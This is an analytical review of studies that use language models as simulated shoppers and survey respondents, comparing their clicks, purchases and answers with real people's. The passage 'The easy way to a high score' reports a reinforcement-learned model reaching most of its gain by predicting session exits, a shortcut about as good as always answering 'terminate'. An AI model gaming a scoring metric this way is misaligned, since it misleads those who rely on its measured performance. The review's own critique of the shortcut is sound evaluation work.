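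The duplicates in the table give some idea of how often two people doing the same task choose the same product. Among the people, 23% of choices duplicated another participant's, or about 18 of 80. If the two groups were equal in size, 20 people did each task, which makes 190 possible pairs per task and 760 in all. Eighteen duplicated choices require at least 9 matching pairs, so a random pair doing the same task matched at least 1.2% of the time. The twins matched their own participants in 1 of 80 choices, or 1.25%. On this evidence, a participant's own twin predicted the purchase no better than another participant's purchase would have. With only one match, though, the twins' true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%.

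The twins also chose the same products as one another about twice as often as the people did (45% against 23%). Sun and colleagues describe this as "slightly more often", which understates the difference. As with a spread ratio below 1, the twins varied less than the people, choosing fewer different products.

To compare routes, the researchers turned each session into a sequence of action types, such as asking Rufus a question, clicking a suggested question, opening a product, reading a review and adding to the cart. The normalised edit distance between a person's sequence and their twin's averaged 0.89. Part of that distance may come from length alone, since people produced 27.3 recorded events per session and twins 10.3. At those lengths, even a twin whose ten actions all appeared in the person's session, in the same order, would need 17 insertions to match it, a distance of about 0.63.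 UXAgent also has no scroll action, so twins could not reproduce some human events. The paper doesn't report the distance between one person and another person's twin, or between two people. Sessions differed a lot, but without those comparisons we can't tell whether a persona brought a twin any closer to its person.

Sun and colleagues interpret the differences as two styles of shopping, in which the twins explore broadly and exhaustively while people narrow quickly to what matters. The counts of recommended products and suggested questions support this, but the total number of clicks does not, since people made 11.7 per session and twins made 5.6. A more cautious description is that the twins opened more of what Rufus suggested and did less of everything else on the site.

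Two features of the study could have produced that pattern without any difference in style. The first is that pop-ups appeared when a person clicked a recommended product or a suggested question, the two things people clicked less than their twins did. Having to justify a click may have put some people off. The second is UXAgent's planning prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model along with the persona. The prompt includes instructions to use short search terms and to replace "repeat until I find it" with a list of named products to look at one by one. If Sun and colleagues kept these lines, they would apply to every twin, whatever the persona, and would help explain why the twins' first messages were half as long as people's and why the twins visited more recommended products.

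### Satisfaction and complaints

People rated their satisfaction with the product they had picked at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and twins rated theirs at 3.97. The gap is a Glass's Δ of −0.58, using the people's standard deviation of 0.91, so the twins' average is about as far off as the average of three randomly chosen shoppers would typically be. The twins' ratings also varied less, with a spread ratio of 0.65.

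Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of this result. They write in one passage that agents tended to judge outcomes more positively than people did, and in their conclusion that agents overestimated satisfaction, but their averages show the opposite. They also report a significant difference on whether Rufus is better than ordinary search, but they write in the heading that agents preferred Rufus and in the sentences below it that people did. That result can't be used in either direction until the researchers correct it.

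The two groups differed more clearly in their open answers. Both praised Rufus for being quick and well organised, and one participant compared it to a personal shopper. But the human shoppers also complained. Rufus mistook one woman for a man and showed her men's clothes, and it mistook another participant, who was looking for the green wedding outfit, for a woman. Some people missed seeing many products at once, as in a normal search, and others worried that the recommendations might be manipulative. The twins hardly ever mentioned a problem, and when they compared Rufus with ordinary search, they favoured Rufus.

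The people were happier with their purchases than the twins were, but also more critical of the assistant, about which the twins had almost nothing bad to say. Sun and colleagues state in their summary that twins "yielded similar design feedback", but this holds only for the praise. The complaint about men's clothes, which only the people made, would help a designer improve Rufus more than the remarks about efficiency.

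Wang's explanation, in Bhatia's interview, is that current agents are too obedient. Someone who wants Adidas running shoes may look at Nike first to see what is in fashion, which helps them feel sure about their decision. The human participants misclicked, looked at products over their budget and opened things they didn't intend to buy, but no twin did any of this. The explanation is plausible because developers train models to finish tasks efficiently. Some of the obedience may come from UXAgent, though, because its planning prompt requires every step to follow the persona's preferences. Nobody has rerun the twins without that rule to see whether they browse more widely.

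### Session data in the personas

Sun and colleagues report building each persona from the participant's demographic profile, shopping goals, interaction traces and post-task feedback. The traces and feedback came from the same sessions that the twin then had to reproduce. The researchers used the observed behaviour to infer how much each person cared about price, how loyal they were to brands, how much they relied on comparing products and how they clarified their requests. Bhatia likewise reports that the team created each twin after the person's session, using the survey, the logged actions, the reasons typed into the pop-ups and the final evaluation.

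Suppose the school administrator from Ohio had taken part, asked Rufus two follow-up questions and compared four chairs. A persona written afterwards might describe her as a careful shopper who asks for clarification and compares several options. If her twin then asks two questions and compares four chairs, some of that agreement comes from the log of her session. Similarly, if she reported high trust in Rufus in a survey and her persona draws on that survey, some of the agreement comes from the survey when her twin also gives a high rating.

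How much information leaked in this way is hard to judge. The sample persona that Sun and colleagues print describes a 34-year-old professional who prefers eco-friendly products under $400 and cares about display quality and customer reviews, all of which could have come from the survey alone. Any leak would normally make the twins behave more like their people, so it weakens the results that look good for the twins, such as the similar ratings and message counts. It does not excuse the bad results, because even with personas informed by what their people had done, the twins bought a different product in 75 of 80 sessions and nothing in another four.

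Each participant did two tasks, so the researchers could have avoided the problem without collecting more data. They could have written the persona from the survey and the first session, then tested the twin only on the second. This would also be closer to what a company could have, which is a record of a customer's past visits but not of the next one.

### What the persona added

Sun and colleagues did not test a twin with an empty persona or compare participants with other participants' twins. Their results therefore show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a persona differs from a person, but not what the persona contributed.

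The task descriptions already determined much of what shoppers did. Everyone in a group shopped for the same product on the same budget, and the monitor group was also told to choose the highest resolution. Income matters less when the budget is given, and nobody was spending their own money. Brand loyalty or a love of novelty could still influence the choice, but a model with no persona would also ask Rufus about a 4K monitor under $400, look at a couple of recommendations and put one in the cart. It might well match the average person on the number of messages sent and on most of the ratings.

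Both missing comparisons would be easy to add. Running sessions for 80 empty-persona twins, at about ten actions each and UXAgent's eight seconds per step, would take less than two hours. Comparing each person with the other twins in the same task needs only the logs that the researchers already have. If a person's own twin were no closer to them in products, sequence or ratings than the other 19, the personas carried no usable information about individuals in this setting. If it were closer, even slightly, that would be the first solid sign in this study that the twins represent particular shoppers.

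In a related experiment, *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers in depth about how they work, built an agent from each interview, and had the agents and the same workers evaluate ideas for new AI products. The agents' evaluations had roughly the right distribution, but individual agents did not reproduce the evaluations of the workers they were based on. The task was rating ideas rather than shopping, and the agents were built from detailed interviews rather than a fifteen-minute survey, so this kind of failure is not limited to Rufus or to thin personas.

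Sun and colleagues note that their study covered only one shopping platform, four products, one agent program and one model, and they expect other models to give different results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) have since tested the effect of changing the model. They used simulated customers to test an AI agent on the retail tasks of a standard benchmark, τ-Bench, and changed only the language model that played the customer. For comparison, they also recruited real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who carried out the tasks by chatting with an agent that ran on GPT-4o throughout. Changing the simulated customer's model moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A company that compared two versions of its assistant, but changed the model behind its simulated customers between tests, could therefore mistake the effect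 of that change for an improvement in the assistant.

### Directional signals

Sun and colleagues advise designers to treat evaluations by agents as "directional signals rather than definitive judgments", especially for decisions that affect customers' engagement and trust. They recommend using twins early, when recruiting a varied group of people is expensive or impossible, and real participants later. In Bhatia's interview, Wang describes the same order, with twins finding the obvious failures first and people coming in when a version is nearly ready. Wang estimates that an evaluation with twins takes three to five days, compared with two to three months for an ordinary user study. Sun and colleagues call keeping people in the loop both an ethical and a methodological requirement.

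Using twins to find broken features is sensible, and the study supports it. The twins could use a live commercial assistant, reach a product and put it in a cart in 95% of sessions. If they suddenly could not do this in a new version of Rufus, that version would have a serious fault, and the team would know within days.

The study does not justify the word "directional", however. A directional signal shows which of two versions is better, and the experiment had only one version of Rufus. The twins' ratings were close to people's on most questions, but the data do not show that those ratings would rise if Rufus got better or fall if it got worse. Testing that would take an experiment with real customers using each of two versions, which is how SimGym, a system of simulated shoppers, is evaluated. The complaints about gender suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of change. If Amazon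 stopped Rufus from guessing whether a customer is a man or a woman, the people who had seen the wrong clothes would presumably be happier, but the twins, who hardly complained about anything, would have little reason to rate it higher.

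## Predicting the recorded clicks of real shoppers

When a twin shops on its own, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, it soon reaches pages its person never saw, and researchers can no longer compare the two step by step. Next-action prediction avoids this by replaying real people's recorded shopping sessions to a language model one step at a time. At each step, the model receives the pages the shopper has seen, the actions they have taken and, in some studies, a persona, and predicts their next action. The following step starts from what the shopper actually did, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones.

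Suppose the school administrator from Ohio has searched for "desk chair lumbar support" and opened the second result. The model gets that page as text, with a name for every button and link. To be right, it must name the one-star reviews link if she clicked that next, or give her exact words if she typed a new search.

### Four weeks of ordinary shopping

Wang, Lu and colleagues (*OPeRA*, 2025) recruited 84 Amazon customers, 51 of whom recorded at least one session, and collected 692 sessions over four weeks. The study did not assign them a product or a budget. They filled in a survey much like the one Sun and colleagues used, and could also give a 20-minute interview. A browser extension logged their clicks, typing and scrolling, along with the pages they were on. After some actions, chosen at random with a probability of 8%, it asked the shoppers for their reasons, which produced 604 explanations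 in their own words.

The team then removed scrolls, which made up two thirds of the 28,904 recorded actions, along with tab switches, page navigation, clicks on empty background and anything involving Rufus. That left 5,856 actions in 527 sessions, of only three types: click, type and terminate (leaving without buying). The extension did not record the checkout pages, so the team counted a click on a button such as "buy now" or "add to cart" as a purchase. They also split a shopper's activity into separate sessions at gaps of about 78 minutes.

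The test used 90 sessions by 15 shoppers, which gave 902 actions to predict. Four models, with no training on the data, predicted these actions once with the persona in the prompt and once without it.

| | Exactly right, with persona | Exactly right, without | Type of action (macro-F1), with | Type of action, without | End of session right, with | End of session right, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
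| GPT-4.1 | 21.51% | 22.06% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 38.9% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.75% | 15.52% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 51.1% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.75% | 31.6% | 25.3% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.31% | 24.3% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 28.9% |

GPT-4.1 predicted 194 actions exactly with the persona and 199 without it. The persona did help somewhat in predicting the kind of action. All four models improved by 1 to 4.5 points at predicting what sort of thing the shopper would click, such as a review or a product option. On the broader choice between clicking, typing and leaving, Claude 3.7 gained about six points and GPT-4.1 about three. Always predicting a click would score 31% on that choice, and only GPT-4.1 scored well above that.

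The last two columns are less encouraging. Fifty of the 90 sessions ended in a purchase, so a program that always predicted a purchase would be right 55.6% of the time. Only DeepSeek-R1 without a persona beat that, by one session, and GPT-4.1 did much worse with the persona than without it.

There are two reasons not to conclude that personas are useless for this task. First, the prompt included an instruction to consider the persona only where it fitted the shopping session, followed by "DO NOT RELY ON IT". Models that followed this instruction would show little effect from the persona. Second, the session itself contains a lot of information about the shopper. Once she has searched for a chair with lumbar support and filtered by price, her age bracket and extraversion score don't add much to the prediction.

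### Wrong clicks and sessions that never end

Clicks on the wrong element account for 548 of GPT-4.1's 708 errors and an even larger share of the other models' errors. A page can have hundreds or thousands of clickable elements (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Shop-R1*), so 21.51% is far better than random guessing. As in the Rufus study, no shopper repeated a session, so the highest realistic score is unknown.

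Searches were even harder to predict. The shoppers typed something 76 times in the test sessions, which gave the four models 304 chances in total. Wang and colleagues' error counts imply that the models reproduced the shopper's text in only one of them.

The models also rarely left without buying. Forty of the test sessions ended that way, but GPT-4.1 predicted leaving only 29 times (5 of them correctly), DeepSeek-R1 five times, and Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 never. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers have optimised these models to complete the task, which in a shop means buying something. Benchmarks for web agents reward the same thing. This probably explains much of the result, but the prompt may have contributed, because it described leaving as what a shopper does when unsatisfied with the search results. People also leave for reasons that a web page doesn't show, such as dinner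 being ready or wanting to think about the purchase overnight.

Newer models may still predict actions that shoppers don't take. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), a benchmark that tests models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, describes a shopper who did not add a product to the cart, although most of the models predicted that the shopper would. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

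### Training on the logs

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger dataset, ShopCART, with 230,965 actions from 31,865 Amazon sessions. The sessions come from 3,526 customers who had joined a beta test and agreed to share their logs, but the dataset has no personas. In ShopCART, 14% of sessions end in a purchase, compared with 61% in OPeRA's simplified data. One likely reason is that OPeRA's participants were paid for each week in which they completed a session with a purchase.

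Prompted models did badly on these logs. The best, DeepSeek-R1, got 11.86% of actions exactly right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 11.69%. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned much smaller open models on part of the data and tested them on held-out sessions.

The logs don't include shoppers' reasons, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reason for every action. For example, a shopper might filter for high ratings because they want something comfortable. Claude saw the page, the action the shopper took, and examples from real customers who had thought aloud while shopping. Some of the small models were trained on the actions alone, and others were trained to write a reason before each action.

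| | Prompted only | Trained on actions | Trained on actions and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, action exactly right | 4.25% | 16.67% | 17.26% |
| Mistral-7B, action exactly right | 4.25% | 14.17% | 15.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, action exactly right | 2.93% | 9.31% | 15.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, purchase F1 | 11.94% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B, purchase F1 | 11.27% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, purchase F1 | 8.60% | 4.73% | 33.99% |

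In the two larger models, most of the improvement in exact prediction came from training on actions, while the written reasons helped more with predicting whether the session would end in a purchase. If 14% of the test sessions ended in a purchase, a program that always predicted a purchase would have an F1 of 24%. No prompted model reached that score, but all three models trained with reasons exceeded it.

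Claude was given each action before it wrote the reason for it, so the reasons don't record what anyone thought. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted better predictions, and they recommend real think-aloud data to anyone who wants to know why people act as they do. OPeRA's pop-up answers are the closest thing to such data here, but only 207 of them remained after filtering.

Repeating the experiment on OPeRA gave the same ranking. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.10% when prompted and 35.14% after training with reasons. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 21.28% in the comparable prompted condition.

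The trained models also reproduced shopping habits that the prompted models did not. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average and used filters less than a seventh as often as they searched. Prompted models kept their first search terms, filtered too much and bought too much. In one session, a shopper typed "tee conector", saw the results and searched again with the spelling corrected. The trained Qwen model predicted the corrected search, while Claude clicked on a product.

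### The easy way to a high score

Exact-match accuracy can rise without the model learning much about shopping, as in Shop-R1. Zhang and colleagues took a model already fine-tuned on ShopCART logs and added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers, a program scores each against what the shopper did, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. They gave partial credit for the right type of action and much larger rewards for the right button or search words. Accuracy rose from 16.76% to 27.72%, a relative improvement of over 65%. Their accuracy by type of action shows where the gain came from.

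| | Clicks (690) | Searches (677) | Leaving (512) | All actions (1,879) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 4.9% | 3.8% | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Shop-R1 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 81.8% | 27.7% |
| A program that always leaves | 0% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |

About four fifths of the extra correct answers are sessions that the model ended at the right moment. The last row, calculated from the test set, shows that a program that always answers "terminate" would score within half a point of Shop-R1. Zhang and colleagues balanced the types of action, so leaving makes up 27% of their test set, compared with 12% of the actions in Lu and colleagues' logs. They noticed the shortcut in the smallest version of their model, which also scored 27.72%, but by correctly predicting 97% of the exits and almost none of the clicks. The main version is better than that, and it doubled the number of searches predicted exactly,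 though from a low base.

Training on logs can remove the bias towards buying, but it can also make the model buy too rarely. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) ran several simulators through whole sessions in a replica of a large East Asian marketplace and compared them with real sessions from that marketplace. Real shoppers had a conversion rate of 13.5%. Two simulators that rely on prompting reached 64% and 31%, while two trained on logs, Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, reached 2% and 0.6%.

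Tang and colleagues' own simulator, RecVerse, works from screenshots. In training, each session is scored as a whole on how closely the agent matches the real shopper in how often it clicks, adds to the cart and buys, and in which product categories it looks at. It bought less than real shoppers too, at 4.9%. Human judges who compared a simulated session with a real one found the real one more realistic 74% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell them apart. For the best earlier simulator, the figure was 98%.

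### One shopper or shoppers in general

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used personas, and the Shop-R1 team say they want to capture the general tendencies of shoppers. Their models can adapt to what a person has done in the session so far, but have no other information about them.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on OPeRA with each shopper's survey and interview in the prompt as a persona. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised exact accuracy from 7.32% to 39.58%. They also trained a version without personas, and tested the model trained with personas after shuffling the personas between shoppers.

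| | Action exactly right | End of session (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's own persona | 39.58% | 79.45% |
| No persona | 37.80% | 59.73% |
| Another shopper's persona | 28.94% | 48.41% |

The drop in the last row shows that the model pays attention to the persona. Wang and colleagues read it as strong evidence that the model has learned about individuals, but a model trained to use personas will naturally do worse with a wrong one. The comparison with no persona measures how much the persona helps. For exact actions, the persona adds 1.78 points, or 16 more correct answers out of 902. Most of the improvement over prompting came from learning how shoppers behave on Amazon.

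The persona helped much more at the end of a session, where it raised the score by almost 20 points. This is plausibly because people differ more consistently in whether they buy or leave than in which link they click. Alternatively, if the training data included other sessions by the 15 test shoppers, the persona could have let the model identify a shopper and predict a purchase because that person usually bought in those sessions. Testing only on shoppers whose sessions were all kept out of training would rule this out.

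The newest system, *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Peking University and Alibaba, has similar results. It keeps a running written account of what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. At each step, a language model proposes four possible actions, simulates the next two steps after each one, and rates how well each fits the shopper's profile and state of mind. Where the ratings are close, a second model trained on real logs picks the most lifelike action. ShopMind predicted 41.22% of OPeRA actions exactly, compared with 37.18% for Shop-R1 and 27.82% for Customer-R1 in the same test. The Customer-R1 figure is well below the one its own developers report.

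Hou and colleagues also let the systems run whole sessions and measured the gap between each simulated shopper's mix of actions and the real shopper's, where 0 is a perfect match. On OPeRA, swapping profiles between shoppers widened ShopMind's gap from 17.2 to about 21.3, so its sessions did depend on whose profile it had. Swapping very slightly narrowed the gap for Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, as one would expect if they simulate a typical shopper.

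Even in ShopMind, knowledge of shoppers in general contributes more to predicting the next step than knowledge of the individual. On logs from the Chinese site Taobao, removing the model trained on other shoppers' behaviour cut exact accuracy from 53.58% to 44.72%, while removing the check against the individual's profile and state of mind cut it only to 50.96%. Work since OPeRA has therefore made models considerably better at predicting shoppers in general and a little better at predicting a particular shopper.

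### What logs add to surveys, and where these fall short

A survey can record whether a shopper says she reads reviews before buying, but not that she misspelled her search, opened the same chair three times and then closed the browser. Logs can also record people spending their own money on things they want, which Sun and colleagues' experiment could not do. In OPeRA's simplified data, clicks on reviews were the most common kind, at 21%, and people left without buying in 39% of sessions, even though they were paid to record purchases.

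Logs might replace surveys as a source of personas. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, infer personas from OPeRA's clicks. For each action, a language model lists the alternatives on the page and suggests beliefs that would explain the choice. It then combines these beliefs into a persona. Chen, Lu and colleagues report that the inferred personas perform as well as or better than those based on surveys and interviews, on tasks that include predicting the next action and inferring the Big Five. For next actions, matching the surveyed personas is a weak result, since those personas barely helped the prompted models. When Hou and colleagues tested the method on OPeRA, it got 6.21% of actions exactly right, against 6.10% for plain prompting.

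OPeRA is also small and not very varied. Wang and colleagues found participants by snowball sampling, in which participants invite people they know. *Customer-Agent* (2026) criticises the result because the shoppers have similar incomes and shopping habits and the sessions are short. Personas have less to contribute when the people they describe are alike, so a sample with students, pensioners and parents of large families might show a larger benefit. ShopCART is larger but has no personas, so it can't test this.

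The simplifications, by contrast, take away information that would help the models. A shopper who scrolls past forty chairs and stops at one reveals something about their taste, but the researchers delete the scrolls. The models in the OPeRA and ShopCART tests also read the page as text, while the shoppers were looking at photographs. Some of the models' errors therefore come from missing information, which better models could not recover from the same input.

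The prompted scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Today's best models would probably score higher, but a newer base model doesn't seem to be enough by itself. ShopMind runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, and its accuracy on the Taobao logs fell from 53.58% to 13.27% when Hou and colleagues removed the part that tracks the shopper's beliefs and intentions.

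## Survey twins compared with people's own repeat answers

No shopper in the click studies repeated a session, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own earlier clicks. Surveys are easier to repeat, so researchers can compare a twin's answers with those the same person gives a few weeks later.

Two groups have compared survey twins with people's own repeat answers on a large scale. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and retested them after two weeks. Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500 by asking 2,058 Americans four rounds of questions, and the fourth round repeated some questions from the first three.

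The benchmark depends on how long people wait before answering again. Sociologists have estimated the reliability of answers to the General Social Survey (GSS) from people who took it several times at two-year intervals. Park and colleagues' participants, who answered again after two weeks, were more consistent than those estimates on 108 of the 131 shared questions, probably in part because some remembered their earlier answers. Consistency over two weeks is therefore a demanding standard for a twin.

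### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

In the summer of 2024, participants talked to an AI interviewer that spoke its questions aloud and transcribed the replies. It followed the script of the American Voices Project, a Stanford study of everyday life in the United States, which starts with the person's life story and moves on to neighbours, police, health, politics and debts. Park and colleagues chose a script from outside their team so that they could not tailor it to their tests. The script had 99 questions, and the interviewer added an average of 82 follow-ups. For example, if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it could ask about favourite trails.

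Participants then answered 177 questions from the GSS, on subjects such as abortion, religion, government spending and confidence in institutions. They also filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, played five games for real money, such as dividing $5 with a stranger, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later the recruitment firm invited 1,458 of them to repeat everything except the interview, and 1,052 did. The twins were about four points less accurate at predicting the people who dropped out, so the published scores slightly overstate the twins' accuracy.

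The newest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model and gives each participant five twins that differ only in their personas. The five personas are a set of five demographic facts, a short paragraph the participant wrote, their other survey answers, their interview transcript, and the survey answers combined with the transcript.

### From 85% to 92%

The well-known figure of 85% comes from the first version of the study, which Park and colleagues published in November 2024 with interview twins that ran on GPT-4o. A later version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, reported 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for both, against 74% for demographics alone. The newest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, from November 2026, reports 88% for interviews, 88%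 for surveys and 92% for both, against 77% for demographics alone.

Much of the drop from 85% to 83% probably comes from a stricter test. Park and colleagues found 27 GSS questions that the interview also asked, almost word for word, and stopped scoring them. Most were facts such as sex, race, marital status and parents' education. One was the participant's star sign, which can be worked out from the date of birth the interviewer asks for. With Opus 5.5, scoring those questions again would raise the interview twins' raw accuracy by 2.9 points.

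The later rise in accuracy comes from the base model. Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o with every kind of persona, including the demographic one. Better models have therefore improved all the twins without widening the advantage of the rich personas by much.

Park and colleagues also corrected errors in the earlier versions. The demographic twins had received about 18 background answers, without age, party or ideology, instead of the five facts in the published description. With those five facts, the figure for GPT-4o's demographic twins falls from 74% to 71%. The analysis program had also scored some GSS answers against the options of a different question and replaced unreadable replies with the participant's own answers. Fixing these errors lowered the GSS correlation for GPT-4o's interview twins from 0.74 to 0.61.

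### What "85% as accurate" leaves out

Suppose the school administrator from Ohio answers 100 GSS questions and two weeks later gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her twin matches 68 of her first answers, it is "85% as accurate" as she is, because 68 is 85% of 80.

A program with no information about her that always gives the most common answer in the sample would match about 59 of her answers, making it 74% as accurate as her own repeat answers. Her twin, built from a two-hour interview, closes 9 points of the 21-point gap between the two, or 43%.

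The newest version gives the figures for the same calculation on the 150 remaining GSS questions. The last two columns of this table are calculated from its average scores. The published ratios can be a point higher because they average each person's own ratio.

| Prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the way from the most common answer to people's own consistency |
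|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 44% | |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin, participant's own paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Twin, demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin, survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin, survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, survey answers and interview | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
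| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic twins score 76%, barely better than giving the same answer for everyone. Twins with rich personas clearly reflect something about individuals. When Park and colleagues ran an empty persona for 200 participants, the demographic twins agreed with it on 75% of questions and with their own person on 61%. Twins given both the survey answers and the interview agreed with the empty persona on 64% and with their own person on 73%.

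Even the 67% in the last column applies only to GSS questions. It does not mean that a twin reproduces two thirds of a person, and it gives no information about which chair the administrator would buy. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that every twin loses information, and argue that a twin only has to be realistic enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable, but it has to be checked separately for each use.

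Interview twins succeed partly because the interviews contain some of the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged that the interview stated the answer to about 10% of the test questions and stated or implied it for 41%. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability for 17 years, which settles whether they have a supervisor at work. Interviews were more useful for such facts and other survey answers were more useful for attitudes, which is probably why the two work better together. Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered the twins' score by only 2.3 points.

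A conventional statistical model could do about as well as the best prompted twins. It reached 72.6% using people's other survey answers and demographics, but it first had to train on other participants' answers to each test question. With about 200 such answers per question, it matched the interview twins. The twins need no such answers, which is an advantage when a question is new.

Interview twins run on Opus 5.5 are also more consistent than the people they imitate. Across two runs, they gave the same GSS answer 96% of the time, while the same 200 people repeated their own answers 80% of the time. GPT-4o twins were about as consistent as people, at 79%, but the changes in their answers came from variation in the model and did not reproduce each person's own changes of mind.

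### Personality, money and experiments

The demographic twins' personality correlation of 0.73 is calculated across each person's five trait scores, so a twin can achieve much of it by reproducing what is typical, as in the earlier example of Ana. On the same measure, the twins with both sources scored 0.86 and people's second answers 0.95. The supplement now includes a stricter version, which tests whether a twin can identify which people score higher than others on each trait. On that version, the interview twins scored 0.56 and people's own retests 0.86.

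On the five-point scale, twins with both sources miss by 0.47 points, compared with 0.65 for the demographic twins and 0.30 for people's second answers. Using both sources therefore closes about half the gap between the demographic twins and people's second answers.

There was no comparable result in the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with demographic personas missed people's choices by 0.27 and twins with both sources by 0.29, while guessing the average choice missed by 0.28. The correlations across each person's five games were higher, at 0.45 to 0.57, but a twin can reach those just by knowing that people usually hand over more money in one game than in another. When Park and colleagues compared people within each game, the correlation averaged 0.11 for the interview twins and 0.44 for people's own retest. One likely reason is that almost nothing in a life story shows how someone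 will divide $5 with a stranger.

On the GSS, the objection about correlations matters much less. For questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people is 0.64 for the twins with both sources and 0.76 for the retest. These figures estimate the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, so they are higher than plain correlations would be.

In the five experiments, the twins with both sources got the relative sizes of the effects about right, with a correlation of 0.92, but the typical effect was 4.9 times too large. A researcher who planned sample sizes from the interview twins' effects would recruit 3 to 20 people per group for experiments that need 21 to 145. The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 for GPT-4o because of a calculation error, and the corrected value is 0.68. With only five experiments, none of these correlations is precise.

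### Accuracy gaps between groups

Stanford HAI described the original interview twins as less biased than earlier simulation tools. With GPT-4o, they had smaller accuracy gaps between groups than the demographic twins. The gap in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 8.6 points for the interview twins and 14.0 for the demographic twins, and the gap between racial groups was 2.2 points and 3.4 points, respectively. The newest version no longer supports the claim for twins built from interviews alone.

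| Gap in GSS accuracy, in points | Political ideology | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Interview | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Survey answers | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Survey answers and interview | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| People's own repeat answers | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The one-point drop in the ideology gap for interview twins could be due to chance, but their racial gap is significantly wider than that of the demographic twins. Survey answers narrow the ideology gap, with or without the interview. None of the rich personas narrows the racial gap.

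The bottom row is a baseline for these gaps, because some groups answer less consistently than others and are therefore harder to predict. The interview twins' racial gap is about the size of the gap in people's own consistency, so it may reflect that difference rather than a bias in the model. Alternatively, the demographic twins may have a small racial gap because their predictions are mediocre for everyone.

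### Five hundred questions to 2,058 people

In January 2025, Toubia and colleagues began collecting their open dataset from 2,509 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The 2,058 who finished all four rounds each spent about two and a half hours on the questions and earned $37. The first three rounds contained 500 questions.

| Subject | Questions | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
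| Demographics | 14 | Region, income, religion, party, employment | Persona |
| Personality | 279 | Big Five, empathy, anxiety, depression, green values, reluctance to spend money | Persona |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic puzzles, arithmetic, financial literacy, guesses about one's own score | Persona |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Patience, attitude to risk, sharing money with a stranger | Persona |
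| Classic experiments on judgement | 48 | Framing, anchoring, sunk costs | Test |
| Purchases | 40 | Whether to buy a product at a randomly chosen price | Test |

The fourth round, at the end of February, repeated the 88 test questions two weeks after the third round but four weeks after the first. The benchmark is therefore a little easier to match for some questions than others.

Toubia and colleagues' test of a persona is harder than the GSS one because their twins had to predict choices about a vaccine or the price of a household product from personality scores and arithmetic mistakes. In the GSS test, a twin can predict a person's view of abortion from their views on religion and sex education, which are closely related to the question.

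The main twins ran on GPT-4.1 mini and had a raw accuracy of 71.72%, or 88% of people's own consistency. The raw accuracy is close to the 72.8% in the interview study, but the scoring here is more generous because it gives credit for near misses. About a dozen combinations of model, format and prompt all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. The study did not include the average human answer as a baseline.

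They also checked whether the twins as a group reproduced the results of the 16 classic experiments. Fifteen of the effects appeared fully or mostly among the human participants both times. The twins reproduced eight of these and partly reproduced two more. The eight included the framing effect, in which people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, and the Linda problem, in which people rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller".

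Many of the failures came from twins that reasoned too well or agreed with one another too much:

- In a guessing task where one strategy is plainly best, all the twins used it, compared with about 30% of people.
- In a choice between two lotteries, every twin preferred the safer one with the smaller prize. People split, and their choices depended on how the lotteries were set up.
- About 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10% risk. Only 4% of twins refused.
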